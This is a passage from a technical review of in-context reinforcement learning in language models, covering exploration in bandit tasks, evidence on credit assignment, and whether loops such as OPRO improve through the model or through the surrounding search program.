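The simplest remedy is to tell the model to explore. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), a direct instruction significantly improved exploration in simple bandits, with GPT-4 achieving the lowest regret. In *Semantic Bandits*, a warning about misleading names had a small effect, and adding "Make sure to explore" had a much larger one, usually lowering regret when the names were misleading and raising it when they were accurate. But in Akke and colleagues' experiments, an explicit instruction changed none of their measures of exploration. Presumably an instruction is enough when the model can see which options it hasn't tried, but it can't tell the model which parts of a huge space are still uncertain.

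Giving the model a statistical tool that estimates uncertainty helped more. With the tool, Akke and colleagues' agents closed about half the gap to strategies that account for uncertainty. When the researchers also removed the raw history from the prompt, the agents explored about as much as Thompson sampling does. However, the effect on performance was unclear, and an agent without the history depends heavily on the tool's suggestions.

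Raising the temperature can also help, sometimes a lot. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on a bandit with the same gap of 0.2 for 500 rounds, with 20 runs per setting. In DORA, their own method, the model lists several new actions and a program picks among them using the probability the model assigns to each. The program picks almost at random at first and more greedily later.

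| Method | Runs that ignore the best arm in the second half (%) | Best arm chosen (%) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85 | 13.1 | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0 | 67.5 | 34.6 |
| Llama, temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 0 | 69.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama with DORA | 0 | 70.3 | 28.7 |
| Greedy algorithm | 46.5 | 51.5 | 48.5 |
| UCB | 1.1 | 82.4 | 17.6 |

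These averages imply that, at a temperature of 0, Llama chose the best arm in every round of two runs and in no round of the other 18. Gurjar and colleagues argue that temperature doesn't produce robust exploration, partly because it varies tokens rather than actions. Two differently worded answers may be the same action, while "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but are different actions. This is a serious problem in text games, but in the bandit a temperature of 1.5 was enough for Llama to beat the greedy algorithm.

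The extra randomness made Llama try the arms, and the rewards in its prompt must then have guided its choices, because noise alone wouldn't favour the best arm. The same model's ScienceWorld scores hardly changed when Kwon and colleagues falsified the rewards. Llama can evidently learn from numerical rewards when the task gives it little other information and something makes it try the alternatives.

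More randomness can worsen a model's choices. When Wang, Ward and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5's temperature from 0 to 2 and loosened a second limit on its randomness, it chose the better planet 65% of the time, down from 98%. The model was already choosing well, so most of the added variety was unhelpful.

Researchers have also trained models to explore. Schmied and colleagues let Gemma 2 reason about its next choice, then used reinforcement learning to update its weights based on the resulting reward. The trained models explored more and acted more often on their own correct reasoning, but their exploration was still not optimal. Nie and colleagues instead taught models to imitate classical exploration algorithms, either with examples in the prompt or by further training. According to Gurjar and colleagues, the further training worked best. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) combines imitation with reinforcement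 learning. In its experiments, training on examples produced plenty of exploration, much of it wasteful, and reinforcement learning then made the exploration more selective.

A related method uses "exploration" in a different sense. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, want a model to consider more ideas within a single answer. If the answer is wrong and has a length L below a target, training adds a penalty of

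η(L_target − L),

where η sets the size of the penalty. The target is the untrained model's usual length on that problem plus a fixed increment. A further penalty discourages repeated phrases, so that the model doesn't reach the target by padding. The method improved results by 4.4% on average on tasks like those in training and by 2.7% on others. But no reward arrives between one idea and the next, so the model has to judge for itself which ideas are promising. This kind of training could give direct ICRL more varied attempts without making the model any better at using their scores.

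### Whose exploration is it?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, exploration often comes from outside the part that learns. An ε-greedy agent explores using a random number generator and a value of ε chosen by a programmer, and it still counts as doing reinforcement learning. Monea and colleagues' system shouldn't be disqualified just because its variety comes from temperature and random changes to the prompt. The source of that variety matters more for claims about the model itself.

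Exploration produced by temperature comes from the surrounding program, because the model's raw scores are the same at any setting. The uncertainty bonus in Berdica and colleagues' hybrid method also comes from the program. When the program instructs the model to explore, both contribute. But in Song and colleagues' Game of 24 experiment, the model did nearly as well when it decided for itself when to explore, so the program's schedule contributed fairly little there.

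Exploration that comes from training is more plausibly the model's own. Once training is over, nothing outside the model prompts it to try an unfamiliar option, and the model is still the one exploring even though it learned to do so in training. It is unclear whether the model has learned to respond to uncertainty or has only picked up a habit that works on bandit problems. Tests on tasks unlike those in training would help to settle this.

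One comparison would show whether a model's exploration is directed. The model would choose between option A, with 9 successes in 15 trials, and option B, with either 2 successes in 5 trials or 40 in 100. B's average is 0.4 in both cases. A directed explorer should choose B more often after 5 trials than after 100, an imitator should do the reverse, and a greedy learner should choose A both times. Raising the temperature would make all three choose less consistently, but it wouldn't turn one pattern into another.

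Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-3.5, measuring how often it chose the least-tried arm after histories of 30 rounds. They couldn't draw a firm conclusion because their histories differed in too many ways. Even UCB chose the least-tried arm between 9% and 46% of the time, depending on which algorithm had produced the history.

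## Do models work out which actions earned the reward?

In a bandit task, each reward follows a single choice, so it is clear which choice earned it. Writing a computer program or running a science experiment takes many steps and may bring only one reward, at the end. To learn from that reward rather than just copy the attempt that earned it, a model has to work out which steps were responsible, a problem known as credit assignment.

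### Passing a reward backwards

Take a game in which the player picks up a key, walks to a door and opens it. Opening the door earns 1 point, and nothing else earns anything. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which includes Q-learning, can carry credit back from the door to the key, because its error counts the estimate for the best next action as well as the reward:

δ = r + γ max Q(next) − Q(current).

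Each step then changes the current estimate by αδ.

Suppose that all estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. On the first attempt, opening the door gives δ = 1 − 0 = 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. The other two actions earn nothing and lead to positions that still have an estimate of 0, so their estimates don't change. On the second attempt, walking leads to a position where the best action is now worth 0.5. The error for walking is therefore

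δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45,

and its estimate rises to 0.225. The key gets its first credit on the third attempt.

| After attempt | Take the key | Walk to the door | Open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

With further attempts the estimates approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Picking up a useless lamp first can never be worth more than 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, because it only delays the reward. A TD learner will eventually skip the lamp, while a model that copies an entire successful attempt that included the lamp will pick it up every time.

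A language model might also skip the lamp because it knows what keys and lamps are for. A better test uses meaningless options and requires the model to combine attempts. Suppose that the player goes Left or Right and then presses a red or blue button. One attempt went Left, pressed red and earned 0. Another went Right, pressed red and earned 5. A third began in the left-hand room, pressed blue and earned 9. A model that assigns credit should go Left and press blue, although no attempt in the prompt did both. A model that copies the best complete attempt goes Right and presses red. (A TD learner gets this right only if it goes over the record again after the third attempt, because it changes its estimate for Left only when it processes a step in which the player goes Left.)

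The two-step task from psychology is a noisy version of the same test. In *CogBench*'s (2024) version, each first choice leads to its usual destination 70% of the time. Suppose a player chooses A, happens to land where B usually leads, and finds treasure there. A learner that credits only the first choice will choose A again, as will a model that copies its last success, but a learner that considers where the treasure was will switch to B. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3's choices matched those of the second kind of learner. Copying can't easily explain that, though Akam and colleagues' simulations give reason not to infer planning from such choices alone.

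### What a network with frozen weights can compute

Evidence about algorithms inside networks can support three claims of increasing strength. An algorithm is possible if a network with some setting of the weights would carry it out. It is present if researchers find it running in a trained network. It is responsible for behaviour if disrupting it changes the network's choices in the way expected if the network relied on it.

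In 2016 Duan and colleagues introduced RL² ("RL-squared"), short for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning. Fang and Rajan describe it as an early example of training a network to learn. The slow process is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights θ of a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) to maximise

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

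averaged over many different tasks. The network chooses each action on the basis of its earlier actions and rewards. Since it doesn't know in advance which task it faces, it can score well only by adapting within the task. That adaptation is the fast process, and it takes place with the weights fixed.

The way a network learns in context need not resemble the algorithm that trained it. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a network trained by a similar method played the two-step task as if it planned ahead, although its training algorithm was model-free. This behaviour doesn't show which algorithm the network used in context.

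Algorithm distillation gets a similar result by imitation, because a transformer that predicts another algorithm's whole learning history well has to reproduce the improvement as well as the actions. A network trained to imitate can therefore behave as a reinforcement learner, so the two accounts are compatible here. But Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that an ability that comes from imitating a reinforcement learner is not very surprising.

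Their own paper has the most exact result of this kind. They study a transformer with linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out one step of the usual calculation. The prompt lists *n* recorded steps, each with a description φⱼ of the current state, a description of the next state, and the reward. The network's estimate of a state's value is w·φ. Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, each layer *l* performs the update

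w_{l+1} = w_l + (α/n) Σⱼ [Rⱼ₊₁ + γ w_l·φⱼ₊₁ − w_l·φⱼ] φⱼ.

The expression in square brackets is the TD error, so each layer makes one pass of TD learning over the whole prompt. In the key-and-door game, if each position has its own feature, the first layer gives value to the position just before the reward, the second layer to the one before that, and so on. The number of layers then limits how far back from the reward the model can assign value.

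They then trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. Training pushed the network towards good value estimates without specifying how to compute them, yet the weights ended up close to those in the proof. But TD learning did not appear when every task had the same state descriptions or the same transitions between states.

The weights of this small network implement the update, so the algorithm is possible and produces the network's output. But the network only estimates how well a fixed policy will do and never chooses an action. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also treat in-context learning in language models as a separate subject, because those models are usually trained very differently.

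Yu and colleagues do cover the choice of actions, in a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. In its simplest form, the algorithm in their theorem gives each option *a* in a bandit the score

score(a) = (c/t) Σ (r − λ),

where the sum runs over the rounds in which the learner chose *a*, *t* is the number of rounds so far, and *c* and λ are constants. With λ = 0.5, an option that paid 1 point in three of six trials scores 0, while one that paid in both of its two trials has a positive score. Failures count against an option, which they can't do in a filtered prompt. Higher scores mean higher probabilities, and the learner chooses at random a fraction ε of the time.

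For one layer of linear attention to reproduce this algorithm exactly, the theorem assumes that the network trains on the algorithm's own runs, that training finds the best possible weights, and that each reward is the option's fixed average plus noise. It also needs the training data to be varied enough to outweigh the noise:

τε/K > (1 − ε) c‖U‖σ²/2.

Here τ is the spread of the options' average rewards across training tasks, K is the number of options, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and c‖U‖ measures how strongly the algorithm responds to reward. The condition is harder to meet when there are more options, the rewards are noisier or choices are less random. In a test with ten options, the trained network's probabilities matched the algorithm's almost perfectly on new tasks.

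The theorem doesn't cover delayed rewards, because a bandit problem has none. Yu and colleagues also say explicitly that they aren't claiming a deployed language model is equivalent to any particular algorithm of this kind.

Their experiment with language models supports that caution. A program sampled several answers to a mathematics problem and rewarded those that agreed with the majority. It then selected the answer that made the model's next answers most consistent and kept it in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME problems, accuracy was 30.1% with the full method, 19.3% without reward labels, 5.8% without the selection step and 6.2% without either. The labels therefore helped only when the program also selected answers. Because the labels were in the prompt when the program measured consistency, they may have helped the program select answers more than they helped the model use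 its history.

A network can also assign credit in a way that matches no textbook method. Fang and Rajan trained a transformer on branching mazes and tested it on one with 127 positions. In that maze, the best move is back towards the root, except at the six positions on the route from the root to the reward. The network seems to work outwards from the reward through its record, marking the steps on this route. To choose a move, it checks whether any memory of its current position is marked. If none is, it heads back towards the root.

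Several tests support this account. Fang and Rajan could read the marks from the network's activity, and the marks spread along the route from layer to layer. Forcing the last layer to use only memories of the current position didn't affect its choices. Restricting it further, to memories without a mark, made its choices worse, which is causal evidence of credit assignment. The algorithm isn't TD learning, however, because estimates of value were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the network through the maze.

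### Inside an ordinary language model

Demircan and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3 70B that tracks temporal-difference (TD) errors, although nobody had trained the model specifically to learn from delayed rewards within a prompt. Switching that feature off made the model play a two-step game worse. How strongly this supports credit assignment depends on the design of the game.

All the points in each episode came from the second choice, so a learner that considers only immediate reward has no reason to prefer either option in the first. The behavioural evidence on credit assignment is therefore the gap in misfit between that learner and full Q-learning. That gap was 135 points, which is modest for several thousand choices.

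Llama often found the best policy, but it could have done so by repeating its highest-scoring episode in full. There were only four routes through the game, and the first seven episodes were random. The chance that these included the best route is 1 − 0.75⁷, or about 87%, so repeating that episode would usually have worked. Demircan and colleagues didn't compare Q-learning with a model that repeats the best episode. They also began the prompt by telling Llama that it was "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", so it may behave differently without that line.

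The interventions are harder to dismiss. When the researchers set the TD feature to a strongly negative value, activity in later layers matched both Q-values and TD errors less well, so later computations of value apparently depend on the feature.

In a second experiment, Llama had to predict a Q-learning agent's moves on a five-by-five grid from a record of its earlier moves and rewards. It predicted the same moves less accurately when the rewards in the prompt were random. Removing the rewards made no difference early on but made later predictions less accurate, and reversing their signs had a smaller effect. Demircan and colleagues then switched off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Llama's predictions became much worse, while switching off four unrelated features barely affected them.

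In this grid, Llama was predicting another agent's behavior and received no reward itself. TD-like signals can evidently help a model imitate a learner, so finding them doesn't show that the model is pursuing reward. The signals also seem somewhat redundant. In the random-walk task, which had no rewards, switching off the best-matching feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% (the maximum possible was 25%), but within a few layers other features were tracking the TD error again.

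The study shows that one large model has TD-like signals that partly cause its behaviour on small tasks. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama performed at about chance level on the two-step game, so the ability may depend on model size. Demircan and colleagues had to train new autoencoders for each task, and they don't know which circuits produce the signals.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in individual neurons. Some encode the expected value of the model's current state, and others encode the error in that expectation. Interventions confirmed that the value neurons have a specific connection to reward. However, the paper is about reasoning, and a model could use such neurons to judge how well an answer is going without learning anything from past attempts.

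Language models can also assign credit explicitly, by writing it down. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), a model reads a finished attempt and writes feedback on each step. A second model then reconsiders each step with that feedback in its prompt. If the feedback makes an action more probable, the method treats the increase as credit:

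credit(s, a) ∝ log [π(a | s, feedback) / π(a | s)].

In a game where the player must fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, about ten attempts were enough to judge accurately how much each action contributed to the reward. Averaging the results of attempts took about 1,000.

The researchers prove that for any change in probabilities, some reward function would justify it, so the theorem can't show that the credit is correct, though the comparison with the true values does. But a model that knows what keys are for could give good advice about this game without any reward, and the experiment doesn't separate that knowledge from learning. Because the method relies on written feedback, it also provides little evidence about direct ICRL. In the closest evidence on direct ICRL, Kwon and colleagues found that shuffled ScienceWorld attempts were at least as useful as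 intact ones, which gives no sign that their model tracked which step earned which reward.

### Fitting learning models to choices

Most research on ordinary language models uses bandit tasks and looks only at the models' choices. Researchers fit a simple learning formula to those choices and interpret its parameters. This method can show how strongly a reward changes the next choice, but not whether the model passes credit back through earlier steps.

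Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 choose between pairs of slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. They fitted the update

V ← V + α⁺δ if δ > 0, and V ← V + α⁻δ if δ < 0,

where V is a machine's estimated value and δ is the reward minus V. The fitted rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. If the estimate is 25 cents, a win raises it to about 47 cents, but a loss lowers it only to 22.5. This fits rather well with Monea and colleagues' finding that models have trouble learning from negative feedback.

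When the prompt also gave the result for the machine Claude had not chosen, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, and Claude learned more from bad results than from good ones. When the prompt attributed the choice to someone else, the asymmetry disappeared. Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers by reinforcement learning on the same kinds of task. These transformers showed all three patterns and outperformed both Claude and people, so the asymmetry may be useful in such tasks.

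A simpler explanation, though, is that the model tends to repeat its last choice. Such a model would stay with a machine after a loss, as if it had learned little from the loss, and would seem to ignore good news about the other machine. The fitted formulas had no term for repetition, so any such habit would show up in the estimated learning rates. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could produce the pattern. The study describes Claude's behaviour well, but it doesn't establish that Claude computes these updates.

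The same problem affects Wang, Ward and Zhang's fits to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. Their formula had a single learning rate, and the fitted values were between 0.09 and 0.33. A second parameter, for how consistently the model chooses the option with the higher estimate, nearly always reached its upper limit of 5. With rewards of 0 and 1 and accurate estimates of 0.75 and 0.25, a value of 5 implies choosing the better option only 92% of the time. The models chose it 95% to 98% of the time at low randomness, so the limit may have been too low. Wang, Ward and Zhang interpret the results as slow learning combined with rigid choice, but they also suggest adding a term for repetition to check whether the formula is wrong.

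Models' choices may also depend on how each reward compares with the alternatives. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found that a simple reinforcement learning formula described models' choices well if it encoded each reward relative to the alternatives available at the time. An option would then get more credit for a modest reward if the alternatives were poor. They also found preliminary signs of relative values in the last layer of a model that had only been pretrained. This suggests that the information is present, but doesn't show that it drives the choices.

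### When the rewards reverse

Changing the rewards partway through a task is a stricter test than a good fit. After 50 rounds in which A was the better option, the prompt contains many choices of A, so copying and rigid habits both favour choosing it again. A model that updates its estimates should switch to B once A stops earning rewards.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including a task with reversals. It also tests a formula that only repeats earlier choices. The formula predicted recorded choices in the reversal task reasonably well, because people often repeat themselves. When it generated its own choices, it kept repeating its first one, so it could not respond to the reversal. Centaur's response to the reversal was weak and variable, and absent in some runs. A good fit to past choices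 is therefore poor evidence of learning unless the model also learns when it generates its own choices.

Other results are mixed. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) tested models on a bandit task whose rewards reversed in a regular pattern. Every model kept making mistakes, and none recognised the pattern over 20 blocks. These models are now old, and a model that fails to anticipate a reversal may still respond to it. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. Language models typically had higher fitted sensitivity to both reward and punishment than people did. More of the models' errors came from sticking to the old rule than from lapses.

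How a model adapts can be more informative than whether it does. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which a model learns whether to answer left or right to each of four nonsense words. Every 15 to 32 trials, all four correct answers swap without notice. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each word has to discover the change four times, while a model that has worked out that the answers swap together can correct all four after one or two errors. Such a quick correction would be good evidence against copying, but also evidence against simple TD learning.

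*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of learning when conditions change, sets a reasonable standard for claims about large models. Researchers should show that behaviour changes after conditions do, with the weights fixed, compare ways of choosing what stays in the prompt, and show what goes wrong when old attempts remain there. To test credit assignment as well, they could change only the second-stage rewards in a two-step task and show the model the new rewards only in episodes that begin at the second stage. If the model's next first-stage choice shifts towards the room that has become more valuable, it can't have copied that choice from a complete attempt in the prompt, because none includes the new rewards.

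## Is the program around the model doing a search?

A model that assigns no credit to its actions can still appear to improve if the program around it selects which attempts to keep. The search explanation is that this selection produces the gain and the model only supplies candidates. Some well-known systems work largely this way, though their results also depend heavily on the model.

### Hill-climbing

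Hill-climbing is one of the simplest search methods. A program starts with a candidate solution, changes it slightly and scores the result. If the new candidate scores better, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the program discards it and tries another change. The method can get stuck when no small change helps, even if a much better solution exists.

A language model can supply the changes. The program gives it the best candidates so far, prompts it for new ones, scores them, keeps the best and repeats.

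Suppose the model ignores the scores and writes variations on whatever is in its prompt. One variation in ten is 2 points better than the original, and the other nine are 1 point worse. If the program always puts the latest variation in the next prompt, the score falls by an average of 0.7 points per round, or 35 points in 50 rounds. If it uses the best candidate so far, the score rises by an average of 10 points over the same 50 rounds. With eight variations per round, the chance that at least one is better is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and the score rises by about 57 points.

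The new variations also get better on average, because the model is varying better originals. Plotting the current score instead of the best so far reveals lucky retrying but not hill-climbing, because hill-climbing makes both curves rise even though the model has learned nothing from the scores.

### OPRO step by step

The best-known loop of this kind is Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. Each round has four steps:

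1. The program writes a prompt with a description of the problem and the 20 best solutions so far, each with its score, in order from worst to best.
2. It asks the model for a new solution that scores better than these, and samples eight answers.
3. It scores the answers.
4. It adds them to the record, keeps the best 20 and starts again.

In one demonstration, the model had to find the slope *w* and intercept *b* of a hidden line from earlier guesses and their errors. Yang and colleagues didn't show it the error formula, because a model can often calculate the answer directly from it. GPT-4 needed an average of 4 rounds and 17 different pairs when the true values were 15 and 14, inside the range of the starting guesses, but 50 rounds and 116 pairs when they were 36 and −1. If the errors fell from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next. That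 is better than random variation, but the list is sorted, so a model could also reach (8, 4) by continuing the sequence without using the errors.

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities, GPT-4 found the best route in all five test problems, after about 10 rounds on average. Ten rounds allow only 80 proposals out of 181,440 possible routes, so blind guessing would almost never succeed, but a model can sketch a sensible route from the coordinates in the prompt without any scores. With 50 cities, GPT-4's routes were 11% longer than the best ones, and GPT-3.5's were 133% longer. A simple rule that inserts one city at a time gave routes 9.8% longer than the best. The experiment compared the models with rules like this one but didn't test the same models without their history, so it can't show how much the history helped.

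OPRO is mainly used to improve prompts. Each solution is an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", and its score is another model's accuracy on about 260 school mathematics problems. One run started from "Let's solve the problem", at 60.5%. It reached 78.2% at step 6 with "Let's do the math!" and 80.2% at step 107 with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". On separate test problems, the last instruction also scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". This lead is slightly inflated because the researchers report whichever instruction did best on the test.

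Small changes in an instruction's wording have erratic effects on its score. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, although it combines the first instruction with one that scored 71.8%. A model can hardly infer from such unpredictable scores how to improve the wording, but a program can still generate many wordings and keep the best.

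Yang and colleagues' explanation for the sudden jumps in their curves is consistent with this account. Once the model finds a much better instruction, it writes others like it, and these gradually push the worse ones out of the prompt. After a few rounds, all eight new instructions are better. The model doesn't need to read a score for this to happen, because the program sorts the instructions and discards the worse ones.

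### Scores and order

Yang and colleagues tested whether the scores in the prompt matter by hiding them while still listing the solutions from worst to best. On both tasks they tried, the model did better with the scores visible. This is some evidence that the model uses the scores, though it comes from only three runs per version. The test understates the total effect of reward, because even with the scores hidden, the list still ranked the solutions and the program still used the scores to choose which 20 to include.

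Another test kept the scores in the prompt but changed the order of the solutions. Listing the best solution last worked better than listing it first or using a random order. A model that relied only on the scores would do equally well with any order, since the solutions and their scores are the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model is more influenced by whatever comes near the end of the prompt. This agrees with Kwon and colleagues' replay test, in which moving the best program to the end made the model repeat it far more often. OPRO's usual order puts the best solution last, where the model is most likely to copy it.

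The researchers also asked the model for 50 instructions at once, with no later rounds. On the mathematics problems, none of the 50 beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test. After about 40 proposals, the normal loop had found an instruction that scored 76.3%. The feedback loop therefore helped, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's use of scores and how much from the program's selection of instructions.

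### The same loop with other models

If the program alone produced the improvement, the choice of model would matter little. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the prompt experiment with smaller models, each of which both wrote the instructions and answered the problems. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | Best OPRO instruction |
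|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 24.3 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 39.4 | 28.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 |

With three of the four smaller models, the instruction found after 100 rounds of search scored lower than a plain sentence written by hand. LLaMA-2 70B's best instruction was "The correlation is present". On the line-fitting problem, LLaMA-2 13B didn't propose a pair of numbers. Its output said that it had tried gradient descent without success, and asked for help. With Gemini-Pro, the search produced a gain of under 6 points, but it took about 170,000 output tokens and 21 hours, compared with 4 hours for the plain sentence.

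A program can select only from what the model proposes, so these failures don't show whether the models misread the scores or just proposed poor candidates. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) draws a related distinction between failing to understand a problem's structure and carrying out the steps incorrectly.

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded evolutionary searches by 15 models on 8 tasks. A model's ability to solve a task on the first try explained only part of its final result. The best optimisers made frequent small improvements and stayed close to good solutions, as a good hill-climber does. Novelty alone did not predict success. Some models evidently supply much better steps than others.

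### What plain retrying would achieve

The success rate of repeated sampling, the baseline for any such loop, is easy to miscalculate. In Song and colleagues' Game of 24 test, a single pass solved 6% of the puzzles. If every puzzle were equally hard, 50 attempts would solve 95% (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), but the measured figure was 49%. Luck in the single pass probably doesn't explain the gap. If every puzzle had the 1.3% chance per attempt that gives 49% after 50 attempts, a single pass over 100 puzzles would solve six or more only about once in 400 passes.

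The puzzles must therefore differ greatly in difficulty. If half of them had a 12% chance of being solved per attempt and the other half had none, the average would still be 6%, and 50 attempts would solve almost exactly half. A smoother spread, such as a beta distribution with parameters 0.25 and 3.9, can fit the same two figures. With that distribution, 100 attempts would solve about 57% of the puzzles, and reaching the 90% that ICRL achieved would take about 35,000. The last figure is too large an extrapolation to take literally, but the returns from retrying clearly diminish fast.

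*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports the same slow growth in several areas where a program can check the answers, with the share of problems solved at least once rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. If all problems were equally hard, the unsolved share would instead shrink by a constant factor with each sample.

Researchers have to run the retrying baseline on the same problems, because calculating it from an average success rate can reverse the conclusion. A loop that solved 70% of the Game of 24 puzzles would look worse than retrying if the baseline were the calculated 95%, but much better if it were the measured 49%.

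The baseline also needs an equal budget. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, so a fair alternative is to draw seven independent answers and return the most common one. When given the same number of tokens, both Self-Refine and Reflexion did worse than this kind of sampling in models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Matching the number of attempts is not enough for ICRL either, because the prompt grows with each attempt. Song and colleagues compared methods by cost in dollars on ScienceWorld, and ICRL kept its advantage.

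### Elaborate search against simple search

The most thorough recent comparison concerns code evolution, in which a language model rewrites programs and the surrounding system chooses which ones to develop further. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two much simpler methods. One samples programs independently and returns the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. The table shows how often each method matched or beat a purpose-built system on the same budget.

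| Problems | Purpose-built system | Independent samples | Random earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

The mathematics comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so individual wins there mean little. Over all three sets, choosing which programs to show by their scores made no consistent difference. This weakens the case for elaborate selection, but not the broader case that the program around the model is doing a search, because every method in the table still used scores to pick its final answer.

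The competition results are the most interesting for ICRL. Independent samples matched AIDE in only two competitions, while showing random earlier programs did so in six. Earlier attempts can evidently help a model even when nobody has selected them for quality, much as they did in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. (Gideoni and colleagues add that text feedback was also important in the competitions, so the programs may not deserve all the credit.)

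How people set up a task can matter more than the search method. When the researchers rewrote one mathematical problem to allow a wider class of solutions, every method improved its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

Other studies suggest that the model's first ideas account for much of the apparent progress. Chan and Mora Jimenez' model beat both random search and Bayesian optimisation (a standard method for choosing the next trial) in nearly every comparison. But its first choice, made before it had seen any score, ranked near the top of the choices that random search tried. Their shuffling test shows that the model did respond to scores later, so its first ideas and the feedback could both have contributed. *Prior Knowledge or Search?*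 (2026), a study of agents that optimise code for particular hardware, calls language models "strong prior exploiters and weak open-ended searchers". It reports that feedback helps where the model already knows the area well and can make results worse where it doesn't.

Repeated feedback sometimes adds no measurable benefit. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model repeatedly adjusted a predictive model and chose which laboratory data to collect. The full loop scored 0.590 on a measure of ranking accuracy, while a version that asked for a single recommendation scored 0.600. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

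Late gains can also be less impressive than they look. On mathematical problems, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took a program from the middle of a run and tuned its numerical settings with Bayesian optimisation. The result often matched or beat the run's final program. The language model had made most of its useful contribution earlier, by changing the program's structure.

### Can the system learn if the model doesn't?

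A clear example comes from Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*. Policy iteration is a classic reinforcement learning algorithm with two alternating steps. It estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking each action *a* in state *s* and then following the current policy. It then improves the policy by choosing

π′(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a),

the action with the highest estimate.

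Before each real move, Brooks and colleagues' program has the model simulate the rest of the episode for each possible action. The model predicts the reward, whether the episode ends, the next state and the next action, using examples from past experience. The program adds up the simulated rewards, with later ones counting for less, and takes the action with the highest total. It then adds the new experience to the record of past experience, so the next round of simulated episodes follows a better policy.

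When the model predicts its next action, its prompt contains past states and actions but no rewards, which appear only in the prompts for predicting rewards. So the model imitates recent behaviour in one role and makes forecasts in another, and neither role requires it to select high rewards over low ones. The program does that by taking the maximum. The computation claim is therefore true of the whole system, which performs policy iteration, but not of the model alone.

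Policy iteration was the only method Brooks and colleagues tested that learned good policies in all six of their small games. One alternative dropped the maximisation step and had the model imitate successful episodes. In a game with two aliens to shoot down, it had only one or two full successes to imitate by the end of training. Policy iteration first learned to shoot one alien, then built on that to learn to shoot both. The model still mattered, since the smaller ones learned nothing beyond the simplest game.

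OPRO is a less clear case. The behaviour claim fits the system reasonably well, because it learns by trial and error from a numerical score and keeps what it has learned between rounds in a record of the best 20 solutions. But it gives one score to each complete solution and never estimates the value of a step, so "hill-climbing" is a more precise description than "reinforcement learning". Song and colleagues also classed OPRO, a prompt-optimisation method, as closer to supervised learning.

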